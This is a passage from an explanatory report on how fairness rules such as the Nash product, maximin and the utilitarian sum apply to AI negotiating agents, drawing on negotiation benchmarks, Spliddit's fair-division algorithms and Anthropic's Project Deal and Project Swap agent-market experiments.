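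The other results are less reassuring. Agents based on Qwen2.5-72B reached a passing deal in 17 of 20 games, but every one of those deals left at least one of the six parties below its minimum, even though 12 of the 720 possible deals met all six minimums. A smaller, distilled DeepSeek reasoning model reached a passing deal in 18 games, and 13 of those deals met everybody's minimum. Instructing every agent to be greedy cut Qwen's success rate from 85 to 15 percent, but lowered GPT-4o mini's only from 55 to 50 percent, a difference of one game.

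*A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* tests planning and learning algorithms, not language models, as players that build an agreement through a series of binding commitments. Its largest games, based on papers from a climate role-play exercise, have 22 players and 45 goals. The benchmark includes a method for finding the best possible sum and product, but the reported results don't use it. Instead, they compare players' payoffs in small games with those of optimal self-interested play, and total payoffs in larger games with the total when everyone acts alone. In the climate games, the best method raised the total by about 27 points and the worst lowered it by about 83, with a wide margin of error.

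Negotiation can lower the total because each commitment needs the consent of only the two players making it. They may misjudge what will happen later, and the commitment may harm players who had no say.

### Where each benchmark puts zero

The benchmarks calculate the Nash product from different zero points.

| Benchmark | Zero for the product | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Buying and selling tasks | what each side has without a deal | a side that gains nothing brings the product to zero |
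| Two-player risk scenarios | each player's lowest payoff in the game | a terrible outcome makes the product behave more like the sum |
| Six-party deals | a raw score of 0 | a deal can score well although one party should refuse it |
| Climate commitments | a payoff of 0, with every player required to be slightly above it | a player can end up worse off than by acting alone |

In a game of Chicken, both players might get 3 if both give way. If only one gives way, that player gets 1 and the other gets 6. If neither does, both get −2. Measured from −2, the equal outcome has a product of 5 × 5 = 25 and the unequal one has 8 × 3 = 24, so the Nash product selects the equal outcome. If both players instead get −10 when neither gives way, the products measured from −10 are 13 × 13 = 169 and 16 × 11 = 176, so the Nash product selects the unequal outcome, as the utilitarian sum does.

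This is reasonable if failing to agree would lead to the disaster. It is harder to justify in the prisoner's dilemma, where a player's lowest payoff comes from cooperating while the other defects. The players can't both get that payoff, so it isn't what happens when they fail to agree. The payoff from mutual defection would be a more natural zero.

In the six-party games, ignoring the parties' minimum scores can change which deal looks fairest. Suppose one party needs at least 60 points and another at least 20. The first deal gives them 62 and 60, and the second gives them 75 and 45. On raw scores, the first deal has the higher sum, product and smallest score. Measured from the minimums, the gains are 2 and 40 under the first deal and 15 and 25 under the second. The second deal then has the higher product (375 to 80) and the larger smallest gain, while the first still has a slightly higher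 sum (42 to 40).

The climate benchmark's two standards differ in a similar way. If a player could get 20 by acting alone, the method for finding the best product would still allow an outcome that gives that player 5. Subtracting each player's payoff from acting alone before multiplying would rule this out, and would also match how the benchmark scores negotiators in its larger games.

### Models as allocators

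A platform could also ask a language model to divide the gains. In a related test, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025, *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*) had 20 models assign tasks to 12 smaller models. A task counts as a benefit to the model that receives it, much as paid work benefits a person. Some of the smaller models solve more tasks at lower cost, so giving them more work raises output but makes the shares less equal.

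Shi and colleagues measured efficiency as successes relative to cost, and equality as 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. They multiplied the two to get a score for each run. The table compares the best and worst models with some simple strategies.

| Allocator | Equality | Efficiency | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give each task to whoever has had the fewest | 0.959 | 38.90 | 36.46 |
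| Favour the most efficient recipients | 0.250 | 122.19 | 31.24 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 0.594 | 53.89 | 30.13 |
| Choose at random | 0.817 | 33.80 | 27.63 |
| GPT-5-High | 0.415 | 44.26 | 17.97 |

Shi and colleagues conclude that most models lean strongly utilitarian. Every model did share tasks less equally and more efficiently than random choice. But none reached an efficiency of 70, while simply favouring the most efficient recipients achieved 122. Random choice also scored higher than 15 of the 20 models. These results suggest poor allocation at least as much as a moral preference. The allocators could see only the three most recent rounds of a run that lasted about 100, which probably hurt their performance.

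The models favoured output, so "utilitarian" is also a loose description of their preference. If the benefit is receiving a task, the total benefit hardly depends on who gets each task, so a utilitarian who counted only the recipients' welfare would have little reason to favour anyone. The combined score isn't a Nash product either, because it multiplies two measures of the whole group instead of the recipients' gains.

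The models' preferences were easy to shift. Limiting the length of their answers made them favour efficiency more, while threats or temptations in the prompt made them share more equally. A platform that wants a particular rule would do better to apply it with ordinary software than to prompt a language model to be fair.

GTALIGN put a rule into training by rewarding a model for the square root of the product of its user's welfare and its own. The square root doesn't change which single answer is best, but it matters when answers vary in quality, because training maximises the average reward. Suppose one way of answering gives both parties a welfare of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, while another always gives both 0.6. The average product is higher for the first, at 0.5 against 0.36, but the average square root is higher for the second, at 0.6 against 0.5. The Nash product would also favour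 the second if it used each party's expected welfare.

### Trials with people

Trials with people show how AI negotiators differ from the users they would represent. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 216 people with language models and Bayesian agents (programs that use probabilities to choose their trades) in the same bargaining game under identical conditions. The Bayesian agents bargained aggressively and often rejected offers. People made strategic concessions out of concern for fairness, while the language models negotiated cautiously and accepted most offers.

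Qian and colleagues stress that similar total gains can hide these differences. An agent that accepts most offers will complete many deals and may produce a respectable total, but it is easy to exploit. Suppose Ana and Ben can share $5 and Ana's agent accepts anything better than no deal. Ben's agent can offer her 10 cents and keep $4.90 for Ben. The total is the same as with an equal split, but the product of their gains falls from 6.25 to 0.49 and the smaller gain falls from $2.50 to 10 cents.

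In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), Kehang Zhu and colleagues offered 243 people an AI adviser, coach or delegate for multi-party negotiations, and participants who negotiated without the AI also benefited. Comparing users with non-users in the same group would therefore understate the benefit of the assistance. The group's total would capture the whole benefit but wouldn't show who received it.

Totals can also hide a consistent advantage for one role. In Liu and colleagues' tasks, buyers did better than sellers when Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview played both sides, scoring 45.6 out of 100 to the sellers' 37.8. With Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct, sellers did better, by 30.8 to 23.1. Each gap is worth about a tenth of the largest possible joint gain. A marketplace that supplied agents to both sides could turn an advantage for buyers into one for sellers by changing models, and buyers could not detect this from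 its figures for total surplus.

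## Systems used outside the laboratory

Spliddit, a not-for-profit website that opened in November 2014, divided belongings and rent among its users. Its designers settled on the Nash product for goods and a form of maximin for rent. They explained to users what each solution guaranteed, but not how the algorithm found it. The site had attracted more than 90,000 users by 2019, according to *The Unreasonable Fairness of Maximum Nash Welfare* (Caragiannis, Kurokawa and colleagues, 2019).

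### Dividing an inheritance

Each user divided 1,000 points among the items on a list. The site valued a bundle by adding up the points for its items, since few people could assign a value to every combination. It set the value of getting nothing to zero for every user, so nobody could gain by falsely claiming to have another offer.

The site's first rule for dividing goods applied the highest of three fairness standards that could be met. The highest was envy-freeness, which means that nobody prefers another person's bundle to their own. The next required each of n users to get a bundle worth at least 1/n of their points. The lowest required each user to get at least their "maximin share", the most they could guarantee themselves by sorting the items into n bundles and receiving the worst one. Among the divisions that met the applicable standard, the site chose the one with the largest sum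 of users' points, not the largest product.

In January 2016, a user who was dividing furniture with his brothers wrote to Spliddit about a test he had run on the site. Three people had each put 200 points on each of five items, and Spliddit had given three items to one person and one to each of the others. Any split of five items into three bundles leaves one bundle with at most one item, so each person's maximin share was 200 points. The 3-1-1 division gave everyone at least that much, and every division had the same total. The Nash product gives two people two items each and the third person one, because 400 × 400 × 200 is larger than 600 × 200 × 200. Spliddit switched to the Nash product on 24 May 2016.

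Caragiannis and colleagues proved that the division with the largest Nash product is Pareto-efficient and "envy-free up to one good", meaning that if Ana envies Ben, removing some single item from his bundle would end her envy.

To see why, suppose Ana would still envy Ben whichever item he lost, and he gives her the item she values most relative to how much he values it. The item's share of his old bundle's value is no larger for Ben than for Ana. She also values that bundle more than her own bundle with the item added, so Ben loses a smaller fraction of his utility than the item makes up of her new total. If the item makes up a third of her new total, for example, her utility has risen by half and his has fallen by less than a third. The product of their utilities is now larger, so the original division did not maximize it.

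The sum fails this test even with two people:

| | Desk | Piano | Lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's points | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| Ben's points | 400 | 400 | 200 |

It gives Ana the desk and the piano, and Ben the lamp. Ben would envy Ana even if she lost either item, because he values the remaining one twice as much as the lamp. The Nash product gives Ana either the desk or the piano, and Ben the rest.

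Maximin can fail with three people. Suppose Carol wants only a painting. Ana puts 667 points on the painting and about 167 on each of two chairs, while Ben puts 400 on each chair and 200 on a rug. Maximin gives Carol the painting, Ana both chairs and Ben the rug. Moving one chair to Ben would raise his total from 200 to 600, but it would leave Ana with 167, below the current minimum of 200. Maximizing the Nash product would give Ben that chair.

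However, a division can be efficient and envy-free up to one good without maximizing the Nash product. If Ana values two items equally and Ben wants only the second, giving Ana both items satisfies both properties. Maximizing the product gives each of them one item, so users got a better rule than those two properties alone would suggest. In more than 95 percent of the 1,281 divisions recorded on the site, the Nash product gave every user their full maximin share. In the rest, every user got at least three quarters of it. The proven minimum for three people is only half of the maximin share.

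When three siblings divide two heirlooms, at least one gets nothing, so every division has a product of zero. In such cases, the site finds the largest group of users who can all get something they value, then maximises the product within that group. A lottery would give the sibling left out a chance of getting an heirloom, but Caragiannis and colleagues thought lotteries hardly appropriate for outcomes that people use only once.

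### Would users lie about the furniture?

Caragiannis and colleagues didn't measure how often users misreported their preferences. They gave two reasons for not designing against it. First, Schummer had proved that only a dictatorship can be both truthful and Pareto-efficient, even for two people with linear utilities over divisible goods. Second, users entered their points in private and presumably had little idea how the algorithm worked.

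The second reason has some merit. Suppose Ana puts 600 points on a car, 300 on a sofa and 100 on a clock, and Ben truly values them at 500, 300 and 200. If both are honest, Ana gets the car and Ben gets the sofa and the clock, worth 500 to him. If Ben reports 700, 0 and 300 instead, he gets the car and the clock, worth 700 to him. But if Ana had put 700, 200 and 100 on the three items, the same lie would have got him only the clock, worth 200, while an honest report would still have got him 500.

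Brothers dividing their parents' furniture are unlikely to work out how to gain by lying, but a program could search for such lies, so the designers' confidence doesn't carry over to a platform for agents. A platform could instead ask users only whether they want each item. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues prove in *Fair Division with Binary Valuations* that if users either want an item or don't, even a group of them can't gain by lying under the Nash product with a fixed way of breaking ties. But Ana then couldn't tell the platform that she wants the car twice as much as the sofa.

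### Dividing the rent

For rent, each housemate put a price on every room, and the prices had to add up to the total rent. The site then assigned the rooms and set each person's rent. Because money can be divided to the cent, the designers could require full envy-freeness, meaning that nobody would prefer another room at the rent set for it. Among the envy-free solutions, the site chose the one that maximised the smallest gain, where a housemate's gain was the price they had put on their room minus the rent they paid.

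Suppose two rooms cost $1,000 together. Ana values the large room at $600 and the small one at $400, and Ben values them at $540 and $460. Ana should get the large room because that gives the larger total value. Any rent for it between $540 and $600 is envy-free, but at $540 Ana gains $60 and Ben gains nothing. Maximin sets the rent at $570, so each gains $30.

The sum therefore determines who gets which room, and maximin determines the rent. This holds for any number of housemates, because every envy-free solution assigns the rooms to maximise total value. Measuring value in dollars also provides the common unit that maximin requires.

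In *Which Is the Fairest (Rent Division) of Them All?* (2017), Gal, Mash and colleagues asked Spliddit users about their own rent divisions. Users found the maximin solution significantly fairer than an arbitrary envy-free one. This is better evidence than a survey about strangers, because the respondents were judging rooms and rents they knew. But it doesn't favour maximin over the Nash product. Both rules pick $570 in Ana and Ben's case, and the comparison with an arbitrary solution mainly shows that people dislike an uneven split of the savings.

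Ben can lower his rent by pretending to want the large room almost as much as Ana does. If he claims values of $590 and $410, the rent for the large room rises to $595, and he pays $405 for the small one instead of $430. If he exaggerates too much and claims $610 and $390, he gets the large room for $605, which is $65 more than it is worth to him. Housemates may know each other well enough to judge how much to exaggerate.

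### A market with no common rule

Most AI agents that trade today have no equivalent of Spliddit's formulas. Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, calls allocation the layer missing from protocols for commerce between agents. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, which ran for a week in December 2025, agents for 69 employees, each with a $100 budget, posted offers on Slack and haggled in ordinary language. The agents couldn't consult anyone once trading began, and nobody told them how to divide the gains.

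Anthropic ran four copies of the market in parallel. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest, so that Anthropic could compare how people fared with stronger and weaker agents. Employees exchanged goods only for the deals made in one all-Opus market, where the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

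| Opus instead of Haiku | Estimated difference |
|---|---|
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower |
| Deals per person | about 2 more |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 higher, too little to rule out chance |
| Fairness rating of a deal, from 1 to 7 | 4.05 with Opus, 4.06 with Haiku |

The median price was $12, so the price differences were large relative to a typical sale. One broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did.

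The utilitarian sum is the same at both prices, as it is for any side payments. Which price the product and maximin favour depends on what the bike was worth to each person. If it was worth $30 to the seller and $80 to the buyer, both rules favour $65, where the seller gains $35 and the buyer $15, over $38, where they gain $8 and $42. If it was worth $10 to the seller and $70 to the buyer, they gain $55 and $5 at $65, and both rules favour $38. A record of prices can therefore show that one agent bargained better than another, but not which deal was fairer.

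### What the participants noticed

On the fairness scale, 1 meant unfair to one party, 7 meant unfair to the other, and 4 was the midpoint. Average ratings near 4 suggest that people saw little unfairness in the deals, but a deal rated 1 and another rated 7 would also average 4.

Before the survey, Anthropic showed participants their results from all four markets without saying which models had produced them. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a difference that could easily be chance. Anthropic concluded that people with weaker agents didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. But a survey of 28 people probably wouldn't have detected a modest preference for Opus, and a participant might reasonably care more about which items they got than about saving $2.45.

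User satisfaction is a poor measure of whether a platform treats its users fairly. Someone who sells a bike for $38 usually doesn't learn that a better agent would have got $65. Anthropic found the gap by swapping the models and comparing prices for the same items, a test that a marketplace could run but an individual user could not.

We can learn little from the pilot about how large the gap would be elsewhere, such as when a tenant's free agent negotiates with a landlord's expensive one. The participants volunteered, worked for the company that made the agents, and were trading with colleagues. One told Claude it was important to be "thought of as nice and not a haggler". They had little reason to build agents that exploited each other. No goods changed hands in the mixed markets, so nobody lost money by having Haiku.

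### Ruthless instructions and better information

Some participants had asked their agents to bargain hard. Their items sold for about $6 more on average, but almost all of the difference came from higher asking prices. After adjusting for asking prices, Anthropic found no statistically significant effect on sale prices. Aggressive buyers didn't pay less either. However, participants had chosen their own instructions, and a sample this small could have missed a modest effect.

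A later experiment did find a small benefit from ruthlessness. Johan Colliander, a Swedish journalist, reports in *AI ska förhandla din lön* (2026) that 201 Anthropic employees in six offices swapped books through their agents in September 2026. Half of the agents were told to be ruthless, and the other half to help everyone, including their own user, get a book they liked. Ruthlessness improved a user's result by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, while replacing Haiku with Opus improved it by six times as much. According to 凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价* (2026), some of the more cooperative agents knowingly accepted lower-ranked books so that every agent could bring one home. On average, then, their concern for others made their own users' results only slightly worse.

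Missing information was a bigger problem. Anthropic's report on the experiment, *Project Swap* (2026), compared the agents' rankings of ten books with the participants' own. After a five-minute chat, an agent put a pair of books in the same order as its user 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Anthropic called this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, and attributed most of the market's shortfall to what the agents didn't know about their users. Even if nobody lied, these rankings would be a weak basis for any of the formulas.

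Knowing what a user likes isn't enough either. In Project Deal, an agent bought its user the same model of snowboard he already owned. It had judged his taste correctly, but a second snowboard is worth much less to someone who has one.

### Learning from lawyers

In October 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic was consulting law firms about how agents should negotiate. Colliander's account cites two people familiar with the company's thinking, who said it wanted to understand how lawyers press a client's case while respecting the need for a reasonable outcome. Anthropic declined to comment. 凤凰网 adds that the company was working on "negotiation norms" for dealings between models, including how wary an agent should be of the other agent.

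Legal practice, like Claude's constitution, has standards of conduct but no formula for dividing gains, so two agents that followed those standards could still push for different plans.

Anthropic had also explored having users sign a document that confirms the agent's task and the rules it must follow, which Colliander compares to a power of attorney. Such a document could state the worst terms a user will accept, or when the agent must ask the user for approval. It could also name a rule for dividing the gains, but that would help only if the other user's agent had agreed to the same rule.

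Colliander also reports that Anthropic's researchers compared AI agents with human intermediaries. American stockbrokers must seek the best available price for their clients, and brokers and advisers must pass licensing exams. The researchers suggested that AI agents might need similar certification and a test of whether an agent has understood its client. In the book swap, the participants' own rankings already provided such a test.
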